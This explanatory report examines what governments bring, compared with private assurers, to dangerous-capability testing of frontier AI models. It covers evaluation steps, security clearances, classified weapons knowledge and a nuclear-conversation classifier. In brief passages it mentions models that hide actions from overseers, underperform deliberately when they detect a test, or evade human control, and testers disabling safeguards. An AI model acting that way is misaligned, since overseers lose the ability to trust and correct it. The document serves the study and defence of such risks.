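# What governments have that private assurers lack when testing frontier AI models

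## How a dangerous-capability test works and who runs one

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build them. These models can write software and answer questions in almost any field, so they might also help somebody break into a computer network or make a weapon. In a dangerous-capability test, testers check under controlled conditions whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm, or help a person do it.

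Dangerous-capability testing is one part of AI assurance. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) uses that term in *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024) for the tools and techniques people use to measure, evaluate and communicate the risks of AI systems. Many developers assess their own models. A private assurer is a non-government body, commercial or non-profit, that tests AI systems it did not build and reports on them. Governments test frontier models too, and the British government argued in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) that part of the job belongs to governments alone. That paper set out the role of the government's own testing body, which was renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025.

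### The seven steps of a test

In October 2024 AISI described its methods in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. They can be divided into seven steps: build the threat model, design tasks, obtain the model, elicit its abilities, grade the output, interpret the result, and act on it. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) describes American draft guidance on automated tests, which has three broader stages: setting objectives, running the test, and analysing and reporting. The seven steps are more useful here because a secret or a skill may be essential at one step and irrelevant at the next.

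A harmless example illustrates all seven. Suppose a bakery sells a famous cake made from a secret recipe and wants to know whether a new AI model could help an amateur copy the cake.

A threat model describes who might cause the harm, what steps they would take, and which step is hardest for them. The bakery's testers might settle on a home cook with an ordinary kitchen, who has to work out the ingredients, buy them, bake the sponge and then set a glaze that nearly always splits. If the glaze is what defeats most people, a model is a threat if it can rescue a split glaze, not if it just writes excellent shopping lists. AISI noted that detailed threat modelling often requires highly sensitive information about particular paths to harm and the people who might follow them. In the example that information is the recipe, and an outsider who has never seen it can only guess that the glaze is the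 hard part.

Testers next design tasks that exercise the hard steps. They often cannot use the real thing, since carrying out a large-scale attack to see whether the model's advice works would itself be dangerous, so they use a proxy, a safe task that calls for similar skill. The bakery would pick a different glaze, from a published cookbook, and ask a pastry chef to confirm that it goes wrong in the same way. AISI draws on several kinds of test:

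- Automated question sets are quick and cover a lot of ground.
- Agent tasks give the model software tools and a goal that takes many steps to reach.
- Expert red teaming puts a specialist in front of the model to probe it by hand.
- Human uplift studies compare people who have the model with people who have only existing tools, such as internet search. Uplift is how much better the first group does.

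An uplift study comes closest to answering the bakery's question, but it is slow and needs careful design, and AISI considers it impractical to run one for every danger. The method is also not yet settled. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft guide, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), for public comment on 24 November.

Tasks must also be new to the model, because a model may simply repeat answers to questions that were in its training data. Scale AI, an American company, developed a 600-question chemistry test with the US government's testing centre. It kept the test data out of circulation for this reason, its head of policy told FedScoop in *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Because this work takes time, AISI tries to finish designing and reviewing a test before the model arrives. Its hardest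 cyber test so far, a simulated company network called Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure, according to The Jakarta Post in *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

Outside testers usually need the developer's cooperation to obtain the model, and AISI gets it through voluntary agreements. AISI wants both the version the public will use and a reduced-safeguard version, which is a copy without some or all of the usual refusals and filters. If testers have only the public version and it refuses to answer a question, they learn that the refusal worked that time, but not what the model knows or what a user could get by bypassing the refusal.

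Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show the most it can do. Testers reword prompts, change settings, connect tools, train the model further on relevant material, and write software that queries it repeatedly and feeds back the results. A model may answer a one-line question about glazes poorly but do well when given a pastry textbook and several attempts. Weak elicitation therefore makes a capable model look harmless. Testers can also overestimate a model's abilities if they tune it on the questions they will later score, so AISI keeps the two sets of tasks separate. AISI acknowledged in 2024 that it had a long way to go before it could claim to get as much out of a model as a well-motivated user could.

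Testers then grade the model's output. Multiple-choice answers are easy to mark but show little of what the model can do, so testers also set open questions and mark the answers against a rubric, a list of what a correct answer must contain. Domain experts write the rubrics. For large batches, another AI model does the marking, and AISI calibrates its marks against those of human experts. If only someone who knows the bakery's secret recipe can tell a correct answer from a plausible wrong one, the testers need that person, or at least a rubric that person wrote. Tasks such as retrieving a hidden file from a computer don't need an expert to mark them, because the model either produces the file or fails.

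To interpret a score, testers need a baseline, which may be the performance of people (experts or novices, depending on the threat model) or of other AI models. Suppose 14 of 20 home cooks set the glaze with the model's help, and 12 of 20 did so with a search engine. Chance alone could easily produce that gap. If the counts were 18 and 3, the bakery would have cause to worry. AISI aims to decide in advance which results would count as crossing a threshold. A surprising result in its automated tests, which take a few days, triggers slower tests that can take several weeks.

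The Zero Energy test shows how hard this step can be. Help Net Security reported in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The comparison with the older model is clear, but the implications for a real company are less so. The result may overstate the danger to a well-defended organisation, because the simulated network had no human defenders, AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. It may also understate what the models can do, because, as AISI pointed out, better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guide could all have improved their results.

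The last step is to act. The bakery could ask the developer to strengthen the model's refusals, or it could assume that copies are coming and change what it sells. Government testers can likewise report weaknesses to the developer, who decides what to do about them. The UK government said at the outset that its institute would not be a regulator, would not designate any system "safe" and would not be responsible for release decisions. AISI also said in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it did not wish to mandate requirements for developers. Testers can also warn the people at risk. After Zero Energy, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on cyber defence, told British organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

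### Who runs the tests

AISI is a research organisation inside DSIT. It tests leading models before and after release, including for cyber misuse, the strength of their safeguards and their ability to evade human control. AISI says that Adam Beaumont, its interim director as of June 2026, was previously chief AI officer at GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence agency.

Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of NIST and the successor to the US AI Safety Institute. By May 2026 CAISI had run more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, as The Decoder reported in *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. CAISI has since changed its name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

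METR is a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that grew out of another research group, the Alignment Research Center. It is best known for measuring the length of tasks an AI agent can complete on its own, based on how long they would take a skilled person.

Apollo Research, which started in London in 2023, tests whether a model deceives people by hiding what it is doing from its overseers or by deliberately underperforming when it detects a test.

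Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, is a security company that tests how well models can carry out cyber-attacks. It works for the developers, which makes it the clearest example of a commercial assurer among the four private bodies.

SecureBio, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, works to prevent pandemics. It helped build the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of expert-written questions about practical laboratory work.

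### The UK assurance market

The market that British ministers describe is much larger than this short list. DSIT estimated in 2024 that 524 firms supplied AI assurance in the UK, with a gross value added of about £1.01 billion (the value of what they produce, less the cost of what they buy in to produce it). DSIT did not count how many of them test frontier models, but its description of what they sell, and to whom, suggests that very few do.

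Only 84 of the 524 specialise in assurance. They are mostly small businesses and account for £0.36 billion of the total. The rest are 225 AI developers, 182 diversified firms and 33 companies that DSIT classes as in-house adopters. These firms sell advice, training and procedures to companies that build or use AI, as well as technical tools for assessing particular systems. The specialists' main customers are in financial services, life sciences and pharmaceuticals. A typical buyer is a bank that wants to know whether its lending software treats applicants fairly, which can be checked without knowing how an attacker thinks.

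The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) distinguishes AISI's work, which covers the security risks of advanced AI, from assurance across the whole chain of companies that make and use AI systems. It also acknowledges that third-party firms are a relatively small part of the market. The roadmap contains a second count, of 161 UK-based assurance firms, which the government did not reconcile with the 524. DSIT's figures leave out non-profits, so a British equivalent of METR or SecureBio would not appear in them. The 524 figure is therefore poor evidence that Britain has firms ready to take on dangerous-capability tests, though it does show a business sector from which such firms might grow.

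### The claim that only governments can do it

The UK government claimed in 2023 that "only governments can run evaluations on issues related to national security", arguing that such evaluations require access to very sensitive knowledge. It did not specify in that statement which part of a test requires the knowledge, or how much of it is needed.

A year later, AISI used milder wording, writing that state-backed evaluators have "unique capability and expertise" to bring information into tests of national-security risk. In 2023 it had ruled private bodies out, but in 2024 it said only that state bodies offer something beyond the benefits it thought any independent tester could provide, such as checking developers' claims about their own models. The change should not be given too much weight, because AISI offered the 2024 post as a way to start a conversation and did not withdraw its earlier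 claim.

The 2023 argument still has a gap. If a test needs sensitive knowledge, the tester must have that knowledge or get help from someone who does. Only governments can run the test if they cannot, or will not, share what they know with outsiders. But they might share it with an outside tester under a confidentiality agreement. The 2023 paper itself included a promise that tests for dangerous capabilities would "draw heavily from relevant expertise inside and outside of government".

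Official testers have since worked in both ways. AISI built Zero Energy with SpecterOps, an American security company, and the NCSC helped review the design. NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives CAISI the job of leading "unclassified evaluations" of capabilities that may threaten national security, which suggests that some of this testing can be done without secret material. The Decoder reported that CAISI's May 2026 agreements with developers also allow testing in classified environments. An unclassified test may still depend on the judgement of an official who has read classified material.

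### Two questions for each asset

Settling the claim requires asking two questions about each of the government's assets, whether that is a security clearance, secret knowledge, a specialist or early access to a model.

One question is at which of the seven steps the asset is essential, meaning that without it the test would give a wrong answer or none. An asset is not essential if it only makes the test quicker, cheaper or more persuasive to ministers, or if a competent tester could find a substitute. The answer may also vary with the danger being tested, since a result that anyone can verify is easier to grade than one that only an insider can judge.

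The other is whether a private assurer could obtain the asset. An asset is acquirable if a firm can buy, hire or earn it, and lendable if only a government can supply it but may share it under conditions. Some assets may be neither, and the 2023 claim holds in full only for a test that needs one of those. If the essential asset is lendable, a private assurer could run the test, but only with a government's consent.

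In the bakery example, an outside tester can acquire the oven and borrow the recipe. The recipe is essential for building the threat model and perhaps for grading, but not for elicitation. The tester can neither acquire nor borrow the authority to change what the shop sells. They can advise the owner to drop the cake, but the owner decides.

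## Security clearances and cleared premises

A security clearance allows officials to give a tester secret information, which may matter when the tester builds the threat model, designs the tasks or grades the answers. The clearance does not in itself improve the test. To use this information, a private assurer may need a personnel clearance for each person who sees it, a facility clearance for the premises that hold it, and accreditation for the computers that process it.

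### Clearing a person

The British government classifies its information as OFFICIAL, SECRET or TOP SECRET. For OFFICIAL material, an employer only has to check a person's identity, right to work, job history and unspent criminal convictions. People who work regularly with anything more sensitive need national security vetting. Two of the levels in the government guide *National security vetting* matter most to a testing firm:

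- Security Check (SC) gives long-term, uncontrolled access to SECRET material and occasional, supervised access to TOP SECRET material.
- Developed Vetting (DV) gives frequent, uncontrolled access to TOP SECRET material. It is also the level for TOP SECRET codeword material, which officials restrict to people briefed on a particular subject.

For Security Check (SC) clearance, officials check the applicant's security questionnaire, employment records, full criminal record, credit history and any MI5 files. For Developed Vetting (DV), they also review the applicant's finances in detail and interview the applicant and referees.

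People cannot apply for UK security clearance on their own, because a sponsor must first confirm that their role requires it, according to UK Security Vetting's guide for applicants, *United Kingdom Security Vetting*. The sponsor also owns the clearance, so a researcher who changes jobs cannot simply take it with her.

Applicants also need a history in Britain that officials can check. The Home Office's *Security checks* page gives the normal requirement as five years' residence for SC and ten for DV, though a shorter stay does not necessarily rule an applicant out. Nationality seems to matter less for SC, the lower level. *Understanding SC clearance criteria and what applicants need to know*, an advice page from the recruitment site Security Cleared Jobs, says SC does not usually require British citizenship.

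Vetting can be fairly quick when the system works. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the performance of UK Security Vetting* (2023) says the targets at the time were to complete 85% of SC cases and lower-level counter-terrorist checks within 25 days, and 85% of DV cases within 95 days. But UK Security Vetting completed only 15% of SC cases and counter-terrorist checks on time in September 2022, and only 7% of DV cases on time in April 2022.

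The service has since recovered. Cabinet Office minister Jarvis (2025), in *United Kingdom Security Vetting*, told Parliament that it was meeting all its targets. Jarvis (2026), in *Defence*, repeated the assurance but declined to release detailed figures. Defence minister Sandher-Jones (2026), in *Defence*, said that officials regularly review the targets and that no standard timeframe fits every case. The 2023 figures are therefore only a rough guide to current waits, and even if the service meets them, up to 15 in every 100 applicants may wait longer.

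### Clearing a company

Vetted staff can read secret papers in a government building even if their employer has no clearance. A firm needs a separate facility security clearance, formerly called List X, for each of its own sites where it has to keep material marked SECRET or above.

The main published rules are in the Ministry of Defence's *Facility Security Clearance (FSC) Policy and Guidance* (2024), which applies to defence suppliers. At least half of a firm's directors must be British nationals who live in the UK, and dual nationals can count. If the board is split evenly, a British chair must have the casting vote. The firm also needs a director responsible for security and a security controller to manage it daily. Both must be British and vetted. Accreditation is free, but the firm pays for any new barriers, detection systems or structural changes its premises need. Inspectors return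 every two years to sites that hold SECRET material and every year to those that hold TOP SECRET.

A firm with foreign investors can still qualify for clearance. Officials ask whether a foreign interest has the power, used or not, to make the company act against Britain's national security. They consider the size of the stake, the sensitivity of the material, and any record of espionage or unauthorised technology transfer. The firm must report any deal that would take a foreign shareholding to 5% or more.

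Cleared firms also count as critical suppliers under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, which lets ministers screen takeovers. Norman (2026) reported in *Government intervenes on foreign takeover bids for UK defence* that the government's screening unit had called in 24 proposed foreign bids. A testing firm that relies on overseas venture capital would have to expect questions at each funding round.

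### Why a firm cannot clear itself

A firm cannot get facility clearance until it has work that requires it. The Ministry of Defence's *Industry Security Assurance Centre* page describes the clearance as "not available on request". The firm needs a sponsor, which can be a government department, a cleared company that wants to subcontract work, NATO or an overseas government. It must also have a contract at SECRET or above and need to do the work or hold the material on its own site.

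A firm can usually bid for a contract without facility clearance, and defence officials are not allowed to favour a bidder that already has it. If bidders must hold secret papers during the tender, officials can grant provisional clearance. Dstl, the defence ministry's science laboratory, starts sponsoring an uncleared supplier for clearance once it has won the competition. Defence rules require the supplier to obtain clearance before the ministry awards the contract.

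Firms that officials already know have an advantage. *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Karner, Knack and colleagues, 2026), which drew on 15 interviews with officials and suppliers, found that the need for List X contractors or cleared staff narrows the choice of AI assurers. Police buyers could not describe sensitive requirements to the whole market, so they went back to the same handful of vetted companies. Some organisations kept assurance in-house partly to avoid vetting a new supplier.

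The Ministry of Defence's rules allow a firm to disclose its facility clearance only to government personnel and other cleared suppliers, so an assurer could not use its clearance to win business from an uncleared AI developer.

### The American rules

The United States has three levels of personnel clearance: Confidential, Secret and Top Secret. Companies obtain facility clearance through the National Industrial Security Program. Like British firms, they need a sponsor, which must be a government agency or an already cleared contractor that wants them for work requiring classified access. They cannot apply on their own.

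ClearanceJobs, a recruitment and news site for cleared workers, reported in 2026 that initial clearances for defence industry staff took an average of 243 days for Top Secret and 197 for Secret. More than half of that time went on the decision after investigators had finished. These are averages across all cases, so they are not directly comparable with the British targets.

American rules on foreign ownership, control or influence are more elaborate than the British ones. A company with foreign investors can still qualify for a clearance if it limits their power. If an investor has a small stake and no right to a board seat, a board resolution barring it from classified work may be enough. An investor with a seat but no control must accept a security agreement, under which cleared American directors oversee classified work. A controlling foreign owner must either accept a stricter agreement,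 which can limit the company's access to the most sensitive material, or hand most of its control to American citizens approved by the government.

Only US citizens can hold a personnel clearance, but a foreign national with rare expertise may get limited access up to the Secret level. Nuclear weapons data come under a separate secrecy law.

### Need to know

Clearance makes a person eligible to see secret material, but officials still decide what that person sees. Under the Ministry of Defence's contract conditions, information may go only to people who have the right clearance, need the information for their work and have authority to work on it. The second condition is the "need to know" principle, so a DV-cleared researcher who tests cyber capabilities is not entitled to see files on biological weapons.

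Under the need-to-know principle, a private assurer could receive the test questions without the intelligence behind them. It could then run the test competently but not judge whether the questions matched the real threat. More clearances would not solve this, because the department that owns the information decides who needs it. The principle applies inside government too, so a government tester also depends on other departments' willingness to share, though it may find them easier to persuade than a private firm would.

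### Accredited computers

Secret material cannot go on an ordinary office computer, even in a cleared building. Officials must first accredit the system, meaning they check it and approve it for material at that level. This complicates AI testing because commercial models usually run on servers that the developer or a cloud company controls. A secret typed into a prompt for one of these models would leave the secure building and might end up in a log that uncleared engineers could read.

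One solution is to install the model on a classified network. Testers can then put secret material in prompts and let the model work through it over many steps. The network needs enough computing power to run the model, and the developer has to trust the government with a copy of its most valuable product. Isolation can also weaken elicitation if the model loses access to the internet or to tools that testers would otherwise use.

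The alternative is to keep the secrets out of the prompts. In the bakery example, testers could ask the model about a published glaze, then take its answers to a locked office and grade them against the secret recipe. This requires a cleared person to design the tasks and grade the answers, but no classified copy of the model. It works less well if the question itself reveals the secret. A long list of harmless questions can also reveal what officials are worried about.

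Companies have put commercial models on classified networks. Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that Microsoft had installed OpenAI's GPT-4 for American intelligence agencies on a cloud cut off from the internet. The model could read files there but did not learn from them. In November 2024, Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon Web Services announced that Anthropic's Claude models would be available to defence and intelligence agencies in a Palantir system accredited for data classified up to Secret.

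Those projects were meant to let officials use the models. A dangerous-capability test may also need an unreleased model or a version with reduced safeguards, and the developer must agree to install it. CAISI's May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI allow for classified testing, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. NIST did not disclose how many of CAISI's evaluations had taken place in a classified environment. If the government and the developer both agreed, a private assurer could send vetted staff to work on the government's classified system and avoid the cost of its own.

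### Whether clearance is a government monopoly

Only governments grant clearances, but many private employees hold them. ClearanceJobs put American industry enrolments in continuous vetting, which monitors people after their initial checks, at about 984,000, roughly a quarter of the total. In Britain, Karner and colleagues point to QinetiQ, a defence company that tests and evaluates equipment at 16 Ministry of Defence sites. Private firms also carry out sensitive security tests under the CHECK and CBEST schemes.

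Governments can therefore give private evaluators clearance, so the need for clearance does not by itself show that only governments can test for national-security risks. A few more evaluators would not strain the vetting system, which received an average of 17,900 DV cases a year from 2018–19, according to the National Audit Office.

Some contractors can sponsor their own staff for security clearance through a scheme called Industry Personnel Security Assurance, but the government can refuse them that status. HM Government's *Industry Personnel Security Assurance (IPSA)* (2021) calls it "a privilege and not a right", which officials can withdraw at any time without appeal. Officials may also distrust outside testing even when the testers have clearance. One person whom Karner and colleagues interviewed thought an assurance process entirely "outside of Crown control" would be neither desirable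 nor trustworthy.

### A 30-person firm

Suppose a London company with 30 staff tests frontier models. An American venture fund owns 30% of it, and two of its five directors are British. It has never done classified work. On residence alone, the staff would normally qualify as follows:

| Staff | Number | SC | DV |
|---|---|---|---|
| British, in the UK for at least ten years | 16 | Yes | Yes |
| Foreign nationals, in the UK for five to nine years | 7 | Yes | Too soon |
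| Foreign nationals, in the UK for under five years | 5 | Too soon | Too soon |
| British, back last year after a decade in California | 2 | Too soon | Too soon |

The company can start with unclassified tests, which all 30 people can work on once they pass any basic employment checks the customer requires. Its first classified work would probably be in a government building. If AISI wanted six of the company's staff to help design and grade tests there, its parent department, DSIT, could sponsor their clearances. If the 2023 targets still apply, SC would take about a month for most of them and DV at least three months. The company would not need facility clearance, a new board or its own classified computers.

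A secure office of its own would take the firm much longer. It would need a contract that required one, and its board would fail the nationality test under the defence rules. Adding a British director would make three of the six directors British, which is enough if the chair is also British and has a casting vote. Officials would then examine the American fund's stake and its influence over the company. The Ministry of Defence's account of the process gives no deadline for facility clearance. Vetting the security staff, altering the premises and passing a site review would probably take many months, and getting a computer system accredited would take further time.

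The firm might not qualify to sponsor its own staff for clearance. Under the 2021 rules, a firm needs at least 20 vetted people, or a forecast that it will have them within three years. This firm has 23 people who would normally meet the residence requirement for SC, so nearly all of them would need a genuine reason to hold clearance. The firm would also need a contract with the Ministry of Defence or its supply chain, or with an international equivalent, and a contract with AISI would not count.

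This threshold may also affect the secure office, because defence suppliers that seek facility clearance must also go through the staff sponsorship scheme. Taken literally, the rules would exclude a small defence supplier that could not forecast 20 vetted staff. Other departments accredit their own suppliers, so DSIT might be more flexible.

Seven people would normally be ineligible for SC, including two British citizens. All 12 foreign nationals would ordinarily be ineligible under American rules. The seven could still build testing software and work on elicitation, as long as their colleagues kept secret material away from them. This restriction would be a handicap if one of them were the firm's best at elicitation, because a cleared colleague might be unable to explain why a particular answer mattered. In exceptional cases, officials can authorise supervised access to SECRET material for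 someone who has passed only the basic employment checks.

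## Classified knowledge of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons

A cleared tester can read classified papers about weapons if officials agree, but the papers are useful only if they change the test. Classified knowledge matters for the threat model, where it may reveal which stage of making a weapon defeats most people, and for grading, where it may let a grader tell a correct answer from a plausible mistake. It can also matter for task design, where it may show whether a harmless proxy is difficult for the same reasons as the real work. Testers may also need it indirectly to interpret a score, because a mistake in the threat model affects what the score means. AISI wrote in 2024 that without detailed risk modelling it could not turn test results into assessments of risk.

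### Why the hard step matters

Suppose a harmful project has four steps, and a person without AI help completes them with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. If the person gets one attempt at each step, and success at one doesn't affect the next, the chance of finishing is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.1, or about 4%. The effect of a model depends on which step it improves:

| What the model changes | Chance of finishing | Compared with no model |
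|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.05% | 1 |
| Third step rises from 0.5 to 1.0 | 8.1% | 2 times |
| Fourth step rises from 0.1 to 0.5 | 20.25% | 5 times |
| Both | 40.5% | 10 times |

Perfect help with a step divides the overall chance by that step's original probability. It could therefore raise the overall chance tenfold at the fourth step, but by only about 11% at either of the first two.

A tester could run her test perfectly and still misjudge the danger if she mixed up the success rates of the last two steps. Suppose she believes that the third step, rather than the fourth, has the 10% success rate, and tests only the third. If the model solves that step completely, she reports that the danger has risen tenfold, when it has only doubled. If the model instead raises the fourth step's success rate from 10% to 50%, she finds no change, although the chance of finishing has risen from 4% to 20%.

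An intelligence agency may know where earlier groups failed, and a weapons laboratory may know that a published method leaves something out. A tester without this knowledge could test all four steps, but that costs more and requires knowing that there are four. She also needs to know whether a person can try again after failing. Someone who can attempt the fourth step ten times has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once, so that step might only delay a patient person.

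Proxies can mislead in a similar way, overstating the danger if they are easier than the real task and understating it if they are harder. AISI says testers should work with domain experts to gather clear evidence that a proxy is appropriate. The most convincing expert would be someone who has done both the proxy and the real task, and for weapons work that person has usually worked for a government.

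Grading can go wrong even when the task is right. If every published recipe for the bakery's glaze gave the same wrong temperature, a grader who relied on cookbooks would mark that temperature correct and the true one incorrect.

Some parts of a threat model don't require classified knowledge. When the threat is an inexperienced person, AISI suggests taking prompts from recorded conversations between such people and AI systems. Any private assurer with volunteers could collect these conversations.

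### Nuclear weapons

Private assurers can do least by themselves in the field of nuclear weapons, partly because of the law. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category of information called Restricted Data, which the 1954 Act that replaced it kept. Restricted Data covers the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons, the production of the special nuclear material that goes into them, and the use of that material to produce energy, except for anything officials have declassified.

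Restricted Data is secret from the moment it exists, whoever produces it, whereas most government secrets become secret only when an official classifies them. Lawyers call it "born secret" for this reason. A physicist who worked out a missing design detail at home, without seeing a government file, would in principle have produced Restricted Data. American courts have never fully settled how far this binds private citizens. In 1979 the government won a temporary order stopping the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere.

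A private assurer needs a reliable answer key to grade a model's answers, and a sufficiently good key might itself be Restricted Data. Hiring better physicists would make the key more accurate, but also more likely to fall into that category. For a British firm, AISI might need the US government's consent to share American nuclear weapons information, because Britain receives some of it under a 1958 defence agreement that restricts passing it on.

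The best-documented case of a government using its nuclear knowledge for AI safety involves the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that maintains the country's nuclear weapons. In April 2024, its specialists began red-teaming Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet to see whether it could help people develop a nuclear weapon, as Axios reported in *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. The specialists later also red-teamed Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

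Anthropic withheld the findings because they were sensitive, so outsiders cannot tell whether the NNSA found anything that a good physicist without clearance would have missed. The NNSA told Axios that its expertise was "uniquely situated" for such work, and Anthropic agreed that it needed the government's expertise. Both are credible, but the NNSA was describing its own value, and AI companies were competing for government contracts at the time.

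More is public about the second stage. After a year of red-teaming, the NNSA and Anthropic built a classifier, a program that sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into harmful and benign, much as a spam filter sorts email. They divided the work as follows:

1. The NNSA used what it had learned from red-teaming to write a list of warning signs. It kept the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to see it.
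2. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier.
3. Anthropic generated artificial conversations from example prompts that the NNSA supplied. This avoided showing officials its users' private chats or showing its own staff the NNSA's secrets.
4. Anthropic ran the classifier on these conversations, and the NNSA checked whether the scores matched the correct labels.
5. Anthropic revised the classifier and repeated the cycle.

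The test used more than 300 artificial prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and raised no false alarms, and 96.2% of its labels were right overall. It labeled the other 5.2% of harmful prompts benign, according to Axios's *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025).

These figures are limited evidence of a low false-alarm rate. All the errors were on harmful prompts, which implies that harmful prompts made up about 73% of the set. If the total was close to 300, only about 80 prompts were benign. A classifier with a true false-alarm rate as high as 3 or 4% could classify 80 benign prompts without a mistake. In real use, nearly every conversation about nuclear subjects is innocent. If one in 1,000 were harmful, a false-alarm rate of 1% would produce about ten false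 alarms for each harmful conversation caught.

Anthropic found false alarms when it applied the classifier to real traffic. When the Middle East was in the news, the classifier flagged conversations that were only about current events. A second system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly labelled them as harmless. The classifier also caught test prompts from Anthropic's red team, whose members did not know it was running.

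The classifier's accuracy measures how well a safeguard works, not how much Claude knows about nuclear weapons. But the project is good evidence of which part of the work needed the government. The NNSA supplied the warning signs and checked the labels, while Anthropic did the engineering with material it could lawfully hold. A private assurer could do Anthropic's part if the NNSA agreed, but it could not replace the NNSA. The Energy Department and ten of its laboratories also joined TRAINS, a wider taskforce for testing AI that NIST announced in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* (2024).

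### Biological weapons

Biologists publish most of their methods, and many of the leading experts work in universities, hospitals and companies. A private tester can therefore hire people who know the subject as well as most officials do.

The Virology Capabilities Test shows what such people can build. It belongs to a set of tests that SecureBio developed with the Center for AI Safety, another American non-profit, according to *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026). Virologists wrote and reviewed its 279 questions, 172 of which depend on an image. The questions cover how to carry out laboratory methods and what to do when an experiment goes wrong. The test leaves out explicitly hazardous material and instead measures, as a proxy, skills that legitimate researchers use every day and that a weapon-maker would also need. A companion, the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, covers pathogens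 that biosecurity experts chose because somebody might use them as weapons.

Götting and colleagues, who introduced the test in 2025, reported that expert virologists averaged 22.1% and OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%. A newer model called Beam is among the highest scorers on the 107 questions that need no image, according to its developers' *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Even Code World Model, built for programming, roughly matched the experts on both tests.

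The test's questions are meant to be difficult, and each expert answered only a selection suited to their speciality, so the experts and models did not take quite the same test. A question can also have several correct options, so guessing is unlikely to work. Even so, a model that scores about twice as high as specialists has a great deal of practical virology knowledge. The test doesn't measure whether a beginner could use that knowledge in a laboratory.

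*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models help novices with laboratory work in biology. Most of the researchers worked at Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, and one was from METR. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and assigned them at random to two groups. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety classifiers turned off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks that together resembled making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

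The main result was the share of people who completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily explain.

The trial could easily have missed a real benefit from the models. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, but so few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People with models were ahead at 21 of the 22 stages tracked, and they succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that models made success less likely, to 2.62.

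The trial resembles the four-step example. Growing cells was the easiest core task, and 69% of the people with models completed it, compared with 55% of those without. Most people failed later, at assembling DNA or producing the virus. The models were poor at the DNA task and often suggested wrong sequences and materials. Even perfect help with growing cells could not have raised the overall completion rate much, because nearly everyone failed the later tasks.

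Experts had also misjudged which steps were hard. Many believed that beginners would struggle to grow cells, since people usually learn the technique by watching others. In the trial, more than half managed it without AI, perhaps because they could watch it on YouTube, which both groups rated as their most useful resource. Assembling DNA and producing the virus were harder than the researchers' consultations and pilot tests had suggested. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted completion rates of 12% without models and 27% with them, far above the actual rates. A private group identified the hard steps by running an experiment, which sometimes works better than asking an insider.

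The experiment did not settle whether the proxy was a good one. Hong and colleagues left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory, simplified the DNA task, and tested the tasks separately. A dangerous virus may also pose difficulties that a harmless one does not. Officials who have studied past weapons programmes may be able to say how much these differences matter, and a private tester would probably have to ask them. Hong and colleagues got some advice of this kind from their advisory board, which included national security experts as well as virologists and had to authorise publication. Two of the trial's funders, the Frontier Model Forum (an industry body) and Sentinel Bio, each had a seat on the board.

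The trial also provides little evidence about the models of late 2026. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, because newer models make fewer mistakes with genetic sequences and people are getting better at using the models. A private assurer could repeat the trial with current models if it had enough money, a laboratory and developers willing to switch off their classifiers.

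### Chemical weapons

Much of the chemistry relevant to weapons is in ordinary textbooks and journals, but very few people may lawfully work with the weapons themselves. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997, bans chemical weapons and lists the most dangerous substances in Schedule 1. Countries may make small amounts of these for research, medicine, pharmaceuticals and protection against attack. In Britain, anyone who makes, uses or keeps them needs a government licence under the Chemical Weapons Act 1996.

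Britain's main centre for this work is Porton Down in Wiltshire, where Dstl makes small quantities of chemical agents to test detectors, protective clothing and medical treatments. Its scientists identified the nerve agent used in the 2018 Salisbury poisoning. They know from experience how these substances behave, what goes wrong when people make them, and which published claims are false.

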